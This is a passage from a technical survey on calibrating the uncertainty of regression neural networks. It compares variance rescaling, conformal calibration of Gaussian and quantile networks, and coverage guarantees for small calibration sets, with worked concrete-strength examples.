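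$$\sigma_l^2(x) = \ln\!\big(1 + e^{\,w_l^\top z_l(x)}\big), \qquad p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{l=1}^{K}\mathcal{N}\big(y;\, \mu(x),\, \sigma_l^2(x)\big)$$

Here z_l(x) contains the features at layer l, and K is the number of layers used. The weights w_l are fitted by minimising the Gaussian NLL on the held-out cases, and the logarithm keeps the variance positive. The final prediction averages the K normal distributions, which all have the same mean. A variant uses one head that takes the features from all the layers as input.

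Heads on intermediate layers generally did better than heads on the last layer. A small neural network on the last layer could match them on ten of the 13 tasks, but only with a well-chosen weight penalty, so the last layer often contained the information but it was hard to extract. The averaged heads had a better likelihood than every rescaled network on nine of the ten QM9 properties and on the face images. On the house prices, a rescaled β-NLL network did better (0.43 against 0.52; lower is better).

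For one energy in QM9, the averaged heads still outperformed the rescaled networks when only 200 held-out cases were available. This is encouraging for small calibration sets, but the underlying network was trained on 110,000 molecules. A network trained on 200 cases would predict means less accurately and probably have less useful features.

A more flexible correction of the variances was risky even with more data. Jordahn and colleagues used isotonic regression to map the predicted variance to the squared error. With 2,410 held-out face images, this raised the test loss of the four mean-variance networks from 3.3–3.6 to 3.9–9.2.

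### Coverage and width after rescaling

The same paper compares these methods with conformal calibration on the same held-out data. The table gives averages over the 13 tasks. The widths are for nominal 90% intervals and are relative to those of constant-width conformal intervals.

| Method | Coverage at 90% | Mean width | Median width | Coverage at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant variance, fitted on held-out data | 89.0% | 1.58 | 1.58 | 92.5% |
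| Gaussian NLL, rescaled | 93.7% | 1.58 | 1.26 | 98.0% |
| β-NLL, rescaled | 93.3% | 1.29 | 1.19 | 98.0% |
| Averaged linear heads | 94.3% | 1.40 | 1.20 | 98.8% |
| One head on all layers | 89.4% | 1.00 | 0.84 | 96.9% |
| Conformal, constant width | 89.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99.0% |
| Conformal, Gaussian NLL network | 89.7% | 1.11 | 0.86 | 98.9% |

The second and last rows use the same type of network and differ only in how they use held-out data to set the interval width. Rescaling made the 90% intervals 42% wider on average than conformal calibration did, yet the rescaled 99% intervals contained fewer than 99% of the true values. Heavy-tailed errors have this effect on Gaussian intervals, as described earlier.

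Jordahn and colleagues also ranked the methods by interval score, which is the interval's width plus a penalty that grows with how far the true value falls outside it. For 90% intervals, the single head on all layers had the best average rank, 1.7, followed by 3.5 for the conformal Gaussian network and 6.1 for the rescaled Gaussian network. But the single head was less reliable by likelihood. On a large pretrained chemistry model with 10,000 held-out cases, its average loss was 2.07, worse than the 0.29 from a constant variance, while the averaged heads reached −1.36. Ten of the 13 tasks come from one molecular dataset, so the averages mostly describe that dataset.

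### When the network ranks cases wrongly

Multiplying all the standard deviations by s leaves their order unchanged, and so does the recalibration curve, since c_τ is the same for every case. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 8 megapascals for half of all concrete mixes and 4 for the other half, but the network predicts 4 for the first half and 8 for the second. Then s² is (4 + 0.25)/2 ≈ 2.1, and s is about 1.46. The rescaled 90% intervals cover 77% of the mixes with larger errors and almost 100% of those with smaller errors.

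A recalibration curve fitted on unlimited data would bring overall coverage to exactly 90%, but coverage would be 80% for the hard mixes and 100% for the easy ones. The intervals would extend 10.3 megapascals either side of the prediction for the hard mixes, where the correct distance is 13.2, and 20.5 for the easy ones, where it is 6.6.

Levi and colleagues tested an extreme case of this. They trained a network on simulated data and replaced its predicted uncertainty with random numbers unrelated to the inputs. After they recalibrated with a curve on 6,000 cases, the predicted quantiles had almost exactly the right coverage overall. Their own check, which groups cases by predicted standard deviation, immediately showed that the uncertainties were uninformative.

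Jordahn and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in practice. One of their comparison methods, faithful regression, prevents the variance output from influencing the features the network learns. On some molecular properties, its errors were larger for the predictions it rated as more certain. After rescaling, its 90% intervals covered 88.0% of the true values on average over the 13 tasks, but were 66% wider than constant-width conformal intervals.

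### One factor for each class

If the ranking of uncertainties is wrong between known groups, each group can have its own scaling factor. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, tested this on nuScenes, a driving dataset with ten object classes that have very unequal numbers of examples. They used two detectors, one based on cameras and the other on laser scans. Each detector predicted a box around each object, with variances for the box's position and size and a similar measure of uncertainty for its direction. Beemelmanns and colleagues fitted either seven factors shared by all classes or seven for each class, 70 in total. They used 40% of the validation data for fitting and the rest for testing.

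The table gives the gap between nominal and actual coverage, in percentage points, averaged over all nominal levels. Every class counts equally, however rare it is.

| Detector and quantity | Uncorrected | Shared factors | Factors for each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, position | 4.4 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| Camera, size | 4.6 | 5.1 | 2.1 |
| Laser, position | 4.7 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| Laser, size | 4.6 | 5.5 | 1.9 |

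For object size, shared factors left calibration worse than it was without correction. A shared factor mostly fits the common classes and can move the variances of rare classes in the wrong direction. Separate factors more than halved the gap for both quantities and both detectors.

The advantage shrank when simulated faults such as snow and fog changed the test conditions. The gap for position with the laser detector was then 6.4 points without correction, 5.7 with shared factors and 5.3 with separate ones. Beemelmanns and colleagues reduced it to 4.0 by also adjusting the variance according to how closely an object's internal features resembled those in the training data.

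The study does not vary the number of calibration cases in each class, although having few of them is the main difficulty in a small dataset. In the concrete example, when the high-strength mixes were twice as noisy as the ordinary ones, a network with one variance for all mixes covered only 62% of the high-strength mixes, and a shared factor would not change that. A separate factor based on only five high-strength mixes has a standard error of about 32%, but it would still raise average coverage for that group to 84%. If the network's variances had been right for both groups, however, the separate factor would have lowered that coverage from 90% to 84%.

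## Conformal calibration of Gaussian and quantile networks

Split conformal calibration also uses held-out errors to correct a trained network, but it ranks the errors instead of fitting a scale factor or a curve. With a finite calibration set, it guarantees average coverage of at least 1 − α for any error distribution, even if the network predicts poorly, provided that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable. Cases are exchangeable if reordering them would not change their joint distribution, which is true of independent random draws from one population.

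### The algorithm

1. Split the labelled data at random into a training set and a calibration set of n cases.
2. Train the network on the training set alone.
3. Compute a nonconformity score for every calibration case, a number that is larger the worse the network did on that case.
4. Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest, q̂, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
5. For a new input, the interval contains every value whose score would be at most q̂.

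For a Gaussian network, the usual score is the error measured in predicted standard deviations. *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* (2023) gives mean-variance networks as an example of this normalised score:

$$S = \frac{|y-\mu(x)|}{\sigma(x)}, \qquad C(x) = [\,\mu(x) - \hat q\,\sigma(x),\;\; \mu(x) + \hat q\,\sigma(x)\,]$$

For a quantile network with lower output L(x) and upper output U(x), Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, proposed the score

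$$S = \max\{L(x) - y,\;\; y - U(x)\}, \qquad C(x) = [\,L(x) - \hat q,\;\; U(x) + \hat q\,]$$

This score is positive when the outcome falls outside the interval and negative when it falls inside. If the network predicts 33 to 51 megapascals for a concrete mix, a measured strength of 53 scores 2 and a strength of 45 scores −6. A negative q̂ makes every interval narrower, so the method can also correct a network whose intervals are too wide.

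If k is larger than n, no calibration score is large enough and the interval has to be infinite. A finite 90% interval therefore needs at least nine calibration cases.

### Why the guarantee holds

The network depends only on the training set, so the same function computes the scores of the calibration cases and the new case. If the n calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, their scores are too. If also no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1.

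The interval contains the new outcome exactly when the new score is at most q̂. This happens when its rank is k or lower, because at most k − 1 calibration scores are then below it. The probability is therefore

$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) = \frac{k}{n+1} = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil}{n+1}$$

Rounding up adds less than one to the numerator, which gives both bounds:

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \;<\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

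If some scores are tied, we can rank them in random order and repeat the argument. The lower bound still holds, but coverage can exceed the upper bound, because the interval includes any new point whose score equals q̂, wherever the random order ranks it. Romano and colleagues saw this with random forests on two datasets of Facebook comments, where many scores were tied and coverage was too high.

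The n + 1 matters most in small calibration sets. With 20 calibration cases and a 90% target, the formula gives k = 19 and coverage of 19/21 ≈ 90.5%. Using n instead would give k = 18 and coverage of only 18/21 ≈ 86%.

The proof does not depend on the quality of the network, so it holds even if the network is overfitted or predicts the wrong variances. The guarantee is for marginal coverage, so the coverage from one calibration set can be higher or lower.

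### An example with 19 concrete mixes

With n = 19 and α = 0.1, (n + 1)(1 − α) = 18, so q̂ is the 18th smallest score and coverage is exactly 90% if there are no ties. Suppose a Gaussian network and a quantile network have both made predictions for 19 calibration mixes. The table lists each network's six largest scores in order, so a row may show different mixes in the two columns.

| Rank | Gaussian network, \|error\|/σ | Quantile network, megapascals outside the interval |
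|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.6 | −0.3 |
| 15 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 17 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| **18** | **2.2** | **3.0** |
| 19 | 3.1 | 6.5 |

Both networks are overconfident, since each network's 90% intervals contain only 14 of the 19 outcomes, or 74%. The Gaussian intervals extend 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the predicted mean, and the 14 outcomes they contain have scores of 1.6 or less.

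Calibration replaces the Gaussian multiplier of 1.645 with 2.2. For a mix with a predicted mean of 40 megapascals and σ = 5, the interval widens from 31.8–48.2 to 29–51 megapascals. For the quantile network, calibration moves both ends outward by 3 megapascals, so an interval of 33–51 becomes 30–54.

The size of the largest score has no effect on q̂. If the worst Gaussian score were 9 instead of 3.1, the conformal multiplier would still be 2.2. A scale factor fitted by likelihood averages the squared scores, so if the other 13 scores run from 0.1 to 1.4, the same change would raise the multiplier after rescaling from about 2.3 to 3.9.

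### Experiments with conformalized quantile regression

Romano and colleagues tested their method on 11 datasets, including concrete strength, with 20 random splits of each. They divided 80% of the cases equally between training and calibration and tested on the rest. They trained the uncorrected quantile network on both halves. The table gives averages over all datasets and splits, with widths relative to the mean absolute outcome.

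| Network | Coverage at 90% | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile, uncorrected | 88.51% | 1.49 |
| Quantile, conformal | 90.05% | 1.40 |
| Mean only, conformal, constant width | 89.92% | 2.16 |
| Mean and error size, conformal, scaled score | 89.95% | 1.81 |

Calibration raised the quantile network's coverage and made its intervals 6% narrower on average, even though the network had half as much training data. Romano and colleagues suggest two reasons. The uncalibrated intervals were sometimes too wide, and negative scores allowed calibration to shrink them. The researchers could also tune the quantile levels used in training for the shortest intervals, since calibration would then restore the coverage.

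For the last row, Romano and colleagues fitted a second network to the absolute training residuals, whereas a mean-variance network learns both outputs together through the Gaussian NLL. The row is therefore not quite a test of a mean-variance network, but both approaches learn the error size from residuals that overfitting has made too small.

The basic quantile score controls the total share of misses, but all of them could fall on one side. An engineer worried about weak concrete might want at most 5% of samples below the lower limit. Romano and colleagues also prove coverage for a version that calibrates each end separately, allowing half of the misses on each side. This raised the average interval width of their quantile network from 1.40 to 1.58, with about the same total coverage. With 19 calibration cases, each end would depend on its single largest score, since ⌈20 × 0.95⌉ = 19.

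### What calibration keeps from the network

Doubling every σ before conformal calibration halves every Gaussian score and therefore q̂, so the final interval μ(x) ± q̂σ(x) stays the same. Only the ratios between the standard deviations affect the intervals, so a network whose σ is seven times too small everywhere ends up with the same intervals as it would with the right scale.

*Conformal risk control for model-form uncertainty in parametric non-intrusive reduced-order models* (2026) points out the drawback that calibrated intervals do not show whether the original scale was right. However, this can be judged from the multiplier. If errors are normal, a multiplier of 2.2 instead of 1.645 suggests that the standard deviations were about 25% too small, although an estimate from 19 cases is rough.

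The quantile correction preserves the differences between interval widths, whereas the Gaussian correction preserves their ratios. If both ends of every interval are first moved outward by 2 megapascals, every score falls by 2 and calibration moves the ends back by 2. In the example with 19 mixes, the Gaussian correction adds 2.8 megapascals to each side at σ = 5 and 5.6 at σ = 10, while the quantile correction adds 3 to each side of every interval.

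Neither correction can identify which cases are hard to predict, and rescaling cannot either. In the earlier example, high-strength mixes were twice as noisy as ordinary ones. If a quantile network gave every mix the same interval width, a single correction based on unlimited calibration data would give 90% coverage overall but only 61% for the high-strength mixes. Correcting each group separately would avoid this shortfall.

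### When the predicted standard deviation is near zero

Calibration corrects a σ that is too small by the same factor everywhere, but it works less well when σ is far too small for only some inputs. Suppose an overfitted Gaussian network predicts a reasonable σ of 5 megapascals for 95% of new mixes and 0.05 megapascals for the other 5%, although its errors are equally large in both groups. An error of 2 megapascals then gives a score of 0.4 in the first group and 40 in the second.

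With 19 calibration cases, q̂ is the second-largest score. If at most one calibration mix has a collapsed σ, which has a 75% probability, q̂ is usually near 2. Ordinary mixes then get sensible intervals, while mixes with a collapsed σ get intervals that extend about 0.1 megapascals either side of the prediction and have almost no coverage.

The other 25% of calibration sets contain two or more collapsed cases. If there are two, with errors of 2 and 4 megapascals, their scores are 40 and 80, and q̂ is 40. The interval for an ordinary mix then extends 200 megapascals on either side of the prediction, so a predicted strength of 40 megapascals gets an interval from −160 to 240. Coverage averaged over calibration sets is still 90%, but one more collapsed case can make the intervals about 20 times wider.

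A common precaution is to add a constant to σ in both the score and the interval. With a constant of 1 megapascal, the errors of 2 and 4 have scores of 1.9 and 3.8 instead of 40 and 80. This keeps the scores from becoming extreme, but when q̂ is 2, the interval for a mix with a collapsed σ still extends only about 2 megapascals either side of the prediction, which is far too narrow for errors with a standard deviation of 5.

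A larger constant would help those mixes, but it would remove more of the variation in width. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) warns that when the constant is much larger than σ, the score is essentially that of a model with constant noise. Romano and colleagues used a constant of 1 for their scaled scores and found that it performed considerably better than none. They had divided the outcomes by their mean absolute value, so this constant was as large as a typical outcome. Much of the improvement may have come from making the widths more similar.

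Even without an explosion, training residuals that are too small make σ less informative. Romano and colleagues argue that if a network nearly fits its training points, those residuals provide little information about which new cases will be hard to predict. Calibration then multiplies σ by a large factor to compensate.

The quantile score avoids the explosion because it involves no division. If overfitting makes the lower and upper outputs equal, the score becomes the absolute distance from their common value, and calibration gives every case an interval of the same width. These intervals carry no information about differences in noise, but they remain usable.

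Some other scores for quantile networks do divide by a predicted width. Kivaranovic, Johnson and Leeb (2019), in *Adaptive, Distribution-Free Prediction Intervals for Deep Networks*, independently proposed a network that also predicts the median m(x), with the score

$$S = \max\left\{\frac{m(x)-y}{m(x)-L(x)},\;\; \frac{y-m(x)}{U(x)-m(x)}\right\}$$

Calibration multiplies each end's distance from the median by q̂. In simulations by Kivaranovic and colleagues, this multiplier was typically at least 1 and approached 1 as the training set grew. But this score, too, can become very large when either end is very close to the median. Sesia and Candès (2019), in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, found that adding a constant to each distance instead, as Romano and colleagues do, typically gives narrower intervals.

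### Widening more where the model is uncertain

Rossellini, Barber and Willett (2024), in *Integrating Uncertainty Awareness into Conformalized Quantile Regression*, offer an explanation for that result. The gap between the two quantiles already reflects noise in the outcome, so multiplying it widens the intervals most for the noisiest cases. The extra width should instead go where the estimated quantiles are least accurate, often where training data are sparse. For example, a rare type of concrete could have consistent strength and still be hard to predict because the training set contains few samples of it.

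Their first method trains several quantile networks, for example on random resamples of the training set, and measures how much their outputs disagree. If g_L(x) and g_U(x) are the standard deviations of the lower and upper outputs across the networks, the interval is

$$C(x) = [\,L(x) - \hat t\,g_L(x),\;\; U(x) + \hat t\,g_U(x)\,]$$

The calibration set determines t̂. If t̂ is 1.5 and the networks' upper outputs have a standard deviation of 1 megapascal for an ordinary mix and 4 for a high-strength one, the upper end moves by 1.5 megapascals for the first and 6 for the second. The second method sorts the networks' outputs at each input and uses the calibration set to choose which ones become the ends of the interval. With upper outputs of 48, 49, 51, 52 and 55, it might choose the fourth, 52. If even the most extreme outputs cover too few calibration cases, the interval becomes infinite,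 so a few networks may not be enough.

Rossellini and colleagues tested both methods on simulated data with 100 cases and one input. Near zero, the data were sparse and the true curve oscillated rapidly, but there was almost no noise. They deliberately let the quantile network overfit. Over 150 trials, ordinary conformalized quantile regression covered far too few outcomes near zero and too many elsewhere, while both new methods kept coverage close to 90% throughout. To save computation, the new methods can measure disagreement between successive passes through the training data instead of between separately trained networks.

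The gains on nine real datasets were mostly smaller, and those tests used random forests instead of neural networks. The second method reduced the interval score by 9% on bicycle rentals and 5% on concrete strength, but by only about 1% on two other datasets, and it was slightly worse on two. The first method stayed within 2% of ordinary conformalized quantile regression on all nine. Rossellini and colleagues suggest that the forests often had close to 90% coverage already, which left little to correct. An overfitted network on a small dataset has more to gain if its errors come from instability rather than from mistakes that all the networks share.

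Two related methods use Bayesian models, which assign probabilities to many possible fits. *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* (Cabezas, Santos and colleagues, 2025) introduced EPICSCORE, which predicts the distribution of the nonconformity score at each input and widens the interval where that prediction is uncertain. It works with any score, but it needs one part of the calibration set to fit the model of the scores and another to find the threshold. An equal split of 60 calibration cases would leave only 30 for each.

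*CREDO* (Cabezas, Sloman and colleagues, 2026) avoids that second split. It draws many models that are plausible given the training data, takes their lower and upper quantiles, discards the most extreme, and builds a wide interval from the rest. Ordinary conformal calibration then widens or narrows every interval by the same constant. The width of each interval separates into noise, uncertainty about the model and the final correction, so a user can see why an interval is wide.

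*QUTCC Quantile Uncertainty Training and Conformal Calibration for Imaging Inverse Problems* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a network that takes the quantile level as an input, and calibrates the levels instead of the outputs. If the intervals between the outputs at τ = 0.05 and 0.95 cover too few held-out pixels, the method switches to more extreme quantiles. Each interval then widens by an amount that depends on the network's predicted distribution at that point. On five imaging problems, this gave narrower intervals than earlier conformal methods at the same coverage. However, the method relies on extreme quantiles, which are the hardest to estimate from a small dataset.

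All these variants have the same marginal guarantee as the basic algorithm. Without assumptions about the distribution, no method can usefully guarantee 90% coverage at every value of a continuous input, so better local coverage depends on how well the method identifies the difficult cases.

### Before and after calibration on ten datasets

Dewolf and colleagues compared intervals before and after conformal calibration on 50 random splits of ten datasets. The uncorrected networks trained on 80% of the cases. The calibrated networks trained on half of those cases, and the other half formed the calibration set. The Gaussian predictions combined 50 random passes through a network with dropout, so they included some uncertainty about the model. The table gives coverage at a nominal 90% and average interval widths in standard deviations of the outcome.

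| Dataset (cases) | Gaussian: coverage | Gaussian: width | Quantile: coverage | Quantile: width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (135) | 86.5% → 90.3% | 2.08 → 2.60 | 80.7% → 90.0% | 2.07 → 2.94 |
| Residential property (372) | 97.4% → 90.8% | 0.70 → 0.71 | 95.0% → 90.4% | 0.69 → 0.86 |
| Concrete (1,030) | 94.2% → 90.1% | 1.21 → 1.28 | 91.4% → 89.9% | 1.21 → 1.32 |
| School achievement (2,161) | 88.4% → 90.4% | 2.87 → 3.05 | 83.8% → 90.4% | 2.65 → 3.10 |
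| Naval engines (11,934) | 100.0% → 90.0% | 0.59 → 0.35 | 99.7% → 90.0% | 0.54 → 0.37 |

After calibration, average coverage was always close to 90%, whether the original intervals had been too narrow or too wide. But on the traffic data, coverage still varied between splits, with a standard deviation of 7 to 8 percentage points. Each split had only about 54 calibration cases and 27 test cases.

Setting cases aside for calibration can widen the intervals. On concrete, the calibrated Gaussian intervals were 6% wider than the uncorrected ones despite having lower coverage, because the network had less training data and predicted less accurately. It explained 82% of the variation in strength, down from 87%. When Dewolf and colleagues used 75% of the available cases for training and 25% for calibration instead, average widths fell by 7% with no significant change in coverage.

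The uncorrected quantile results need some caution. Dewolf and colleagues report a "softening" factor of two, which suggests that they trained at τ = 0.10 and 0.90 instead of 0.05 and 0.95. The nominal level before calibration would then have been 80%, and the 80.7% coverage on traffic would meet it. They also used held-out coverage and width to decide when to stop training, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the pinball loss.

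Calibrated intervals could have correct coverage and still be too wide to be useful. On two very skewed datasets about blogs and Facebook comments, the calibrated Gaussian networks had 90% coverage, but the average widths of their intervals were so large that Dewolf and colleagues left them out of the results. The calibrated quantile networks' intervals had average widths below 0.3 on the same data.

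### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

If new cases come from a different population, the new score is no longer equally likely to have each rank, and the proof fails. Suppose an engineer calibrates intervals on ordinary concrete with a noise standard deviation of 5 megapascals, and the plant then switches entirely to high-strength mixes with a standard deviation of 10. Even if the predicted means remain correct, intervals extending 8.2 megapascals either side of the mean cover 59% of the new outcomes, and more calibration data from ordinary mixes would not help.

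Balancing the calibration set can also break exchangeability. If the noisier high-strength mixes make up half of the calibration set but only 5% of new mixes, a network with a single width will get intervals that are too wide, as it did when training weighted the two groups equally. A balanced set can be useful for calibrating each group separately, but not for finding one threshold for both.

Calibrating on the training set is another violation, because the network has already adjusted to those outcomes. When Dewolf and colleagues used all the available data for both training and calibration, coverage fell sharply for some models.

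*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) shows that the guarantee can fail badly at a different hospital. The study trained five classifiers, none of them a neural network, to detect chronic kidney disease, using data from 279 patients at a hospital in Vellore, India. Because the outcome was a diagnosis, conformal calibration produced sets of possible labels instead of intervals. The calibration set had 60 patients, and the nominal level was 90%.

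Coverage was between 80% and 98% on 61 other patients from Vellore, but only between 21% and 25% on 97 patients from a hospital in Boston. Most of the Boston sets still contained a single label, so they looked precise but were usually wrong.

The classifiers separated sick from healthy patients perfectly on the Vellore test set but did little better than chance in Boston. The populations were very different, with kidney disease in 62.5% of the Vellore patients and 23.7% of the Boston patients. The Boston data also lacked seven of the 24 inputs, which Eniolade filled in with typical Vellore values. The Boston records came from a small demonstration dataset, and Eniolade describes the comparison as a stress test. The comparison does not show how much coverage a typical hospital would lose.

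The lowest coverage in Vellore was 80%, for logistic regression. With 60 calibration cases and 61 test cases, measured coverage has a standard deviation of about five percentage points, so one result this low among five classifiers could easily be due to chance and does not show that the guarantee failed there too. Eniolade attributes the low coverage to poorly calibrated probabilities, but the proof of the guarantee does not require well-calibrated ones.

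Eniolade suggests using a fall in coverage as a warning that a model has left its valid domain. Measuring that fall requires true outcomes from the new setting. If coverage had fallen to 25%, about 15 of 20 newly labelled cases would lie outside their intervals, and the problem would be obvious. A fall to 80% would be much harder to detect. It would produce about four misses in 20 cases, and intervals with a true coverage of 90% produce four or more about 13% of the time.

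## What a small calibration set can guarantee

Split conformal calibration guarantees 90% coverage on average over all the calibration sets a user might have drawn, but the user has only one. In the example with 19 concrete mixes, the 18th smallest score for the Gaussian network was 2.2. Another 19 mixes from the same plant might have given 1.7 or 2.9, and the engineer would have used narrower or wider intervals for every later mix. This variation in coverage depends only on the number of calibration cases and the rank of the chosen score, so the engineer can calculate it in advance.

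### The distribution of true coverage

Let the true coverage C be the share of all future cases that the intervals contain, for one trained network and one calibration set. Assume that the calibration cases and future cases are independent draws from one population, and that the scores have a continuous distribution function F. A new score is at most q̂ with probability F(q̂), so C = F(q̂). The threshold q̂ is the k-th smallest of n calibration scores, and the distribution of C follows in three steps:

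1. Replacing each score Sᵢ with F(Sᵢ) gives a number that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the errors.
2. F keeps the scores in order, so C is the k-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers.
3. C is at most c exactly when at least k of the n numbers are at most c. Each number has probability c of this, so the count is binomial.

$$P(C \le c) = \sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}c^{\,j}(1-c)^{n-j}$$

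This is the distribution function of a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, which has

$$\mathbb{E}[C] = \frac{k}{n+1}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(C) = \frac{1}{n+2}\cdot\frac{k}{n+1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n+1}\right)$$

The mean is the marginal coverage from the ranking argument. Neither formula depends on the network, so a better network gives narrower intervals but not more predictable coverage. If some scores are tied, the probability of low coverage is the same or smaller.

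Vovk (2012) proved the binomial condition for conformal calibration in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* and traced it to work on tolerance regions by Samuel Wilks, Henry Scheffé and John Tukey in the 1940s. In the simplest case, a statistician ranks a sample of measurements and uses two of them as limits for future measurements. Conformal calibration does the same with nonconformity scores.

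### Coverage with 20, 100 and 1,000 cases

The table applies the Beta distribution to a nominal level of 90%. The last column gives the coverage that 95% of calibration sets exceed.

| Calibration cases | Rank k | Mean coverage | Sets below 90% | Sets below 85% | Sets below 80% | 95% of sets exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 90.5% | 39% | 18% | 7% | 78.4% |
| 100 | 91 | 90.1% | 45% | 6% | 0.2% | 84.8% |
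| 1,000 | 901 | 90.0% | 48% | almost none | almost none | 88.4% |

Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues report that around 46% of calibration sets of 100 cases give coverage below 90%, and around 10% give coverage below 86%. The exact values are 45% and 9%.

A larger calibration set makes shortfalls in coverage much smaller but not rarer. The standard deviation of true coverage is 6.3 percentage points with 20 cases, 3.0 with 100 and 0.9 with 1,000, so halving it takes about four times as many cases. The share of calibration sets that give less than 90% coverage rises towards one half as the sets grow, because the distribution of true coverage becomes more symmetric around its mean.

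Measured coverage varies even more because, as *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) points out, the finite test set adds its own sampling error. At a nominal 90%, its variance is roughly 0.09 × (1/n + 1/m) for n calibration cases and m test cases. For the traffic data discussed earlier (n ≈ 54, m ≈ 27), this gives a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, close to the 7 to 8 that Dewolf and colleagues observed.

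Error rates varied somewhat in Vovk's experiment even with large sets. Vovk calibrated a spam filter on 999 messages and tested it on 1,000, repeating the random split eight times. At a nominal error rate of 5%, the measured rate ranged from 4.1% to 7.7%.

The Beta distribution also requires independent calibration cases. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) studies how dependence between calibration scores, or a change in the population, distorts this distribution. Suppose an engineer crushes two samples from each of 20 batches, and both samples from a batch have almost the same score. The usual rank for 40 cases is 37, which falls in the 19th of the 20 pairs when ordered by score, so coverage for new batches varies as it would with 20 independent cases. It has a 7% chance of being below 80%, compared with 3% for 40 independent cases.

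### The smallest usable calibration sets

A finite interval needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration cases, which is nine for a 90% interval and 19 for a 95% interval. With nine cases, the threshold is the largest score. Coverage averaged over calibration sets is then exactly 90%, but 13% of calibration sets give true coverage below 80%.

Being confident of the coverage from one particular calibration set takes more cases than guaranteeing average coverage over many such sets. If the threshold is the largest score, true coverage is below c only when all n uniform numbers are below c, which has probability cⁿ. To be 95% sure of at least 90% coverage, n must satisfy 0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05. The smallest such n is 29, since 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047 and 0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.052. The table gives the minimum n for other levels.

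| Required coverage | Finite interval, right on average | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 11 | 14 | 21 |
| 90% | 9 | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 95% | 19 | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 99% | 99 | 230 | 299 | 459 |

At each minimum calibration set size, the interval width depends only on the calibration case with the largest score. One mislabelled concrete sample could therefore double the width of every interval. With more cases, a score below the largest can set the width, so the most extreme scores no longer affect it.

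### A guarantee for the calibration set at hand

Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues propose replacing the guarantee about average coverage with one about a single calibration set. The user chooses a minimum acceptable coverage C_min and a small probability δ of falling short of it, and the intervals must satisfy

$$P(C \ge C_{\min}) \ge 1-\delta$$

The Beta distribution turns this requirement into a rule for the rank. The probability of falling short is P(C < C_min), so the right threshold is the k-th smallest score for the smallest k that satisfies

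$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}C_{\min}^{\,j}(1-C_{\min})^{n-j} \le \delta$$

With 100 cases, C_min = 90% and δ = 5%, the rule gives rank 96, because the probability of coverage below 90% is 5.8% at rank 95 and 2.4% at rank 96. Standard conformal calibration would use rank 91 but is otherwise the same. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues find the rank by treating k as a continuous number, solving for the value at which this probability equals δ, and rounding up.

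The equation in their paper sets the probability of falling short to 1 − δ instead of δ, which is probably a misprint. With 100 cases, the equation as printed would lead to rank 86, and about 93% of calibration sets would then give less than 90% coverage. Their simulations show coverage moving upwards, as it does under the rule above, and a related formula in the appendix uses δ correctly.

The stronger guarantee makes intervals wider. The table compares the two ranks for a 90% target and δ = 5%. The last column assumes normal errors and intervals of constant width.

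| Calibration cases | Standard rank | Rank for 95% confidence | Mean coverage at the higher rank | Extra width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 27 | 29 | 96.7% | about 35% |
| 50 | 46 | 49 | 96.1% | about 27% |
| 100 | 91 | 96 | 95.0% | about 20% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 916 | 91.5% | about 5% |

Using a higher quantile widens the interval more when the errors have heavier tails. Going from the true 90% point of the absolute errors to the 95% point adds 19% to the width for normal errors, but 35% for errors that follow a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

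Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues suggest accepting a lower minimum coverage or less confidence if the intervals become too wide. With 100 cases, a user who wants to be 95% sure of at least 85% coverage needs only rank 92, one above the standard rank. A user who wants to be 80% sure of at least 90% coverage needs rank 94. The first option widens the intervals very little and still rules out most serious shortfalls.

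The same formula also applies to existing intervals. For the 19 concrete mixes, with the threshold at the 18th smallest score, the engineer can be 95% sure only that true coverage is at least 77%. Using the largest score, 3.1, as the threshold would raise that lower bound to 85%, but it would widen the interval for a mix with a predicted mean of 40 megapascals and σ = 5 from 29–51 to 24.5–55.5. The engineer could still be only 86% sure that true coverage is at least 90%, and greater certainty would require testing more mixes.

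Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, uses the same law for two-class classifiers and calls the rule the Small-Sample Beta Correction. The rule chooses the least conservative rank that meets the requirement, separately for each class. Zwart also warns that such exact guarantees apply only to a rule fixed beforehand. An engineer who tries several networks on the calibration set and keeps the one with the narrowest intervals can no longer rely on the calculated probability. Checking the chosen intervals on a separate labelled set solves this, but a small dataset has few cases to spare.

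### Simpler bounds and their cost

Vovk also derived a simpler formula from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, restates it for a calibration set of n cases and any margin γ:

$$P(C \ge 1-\alpha-\gamma) \ge 1 - e^{-2n\gamma^2}$$

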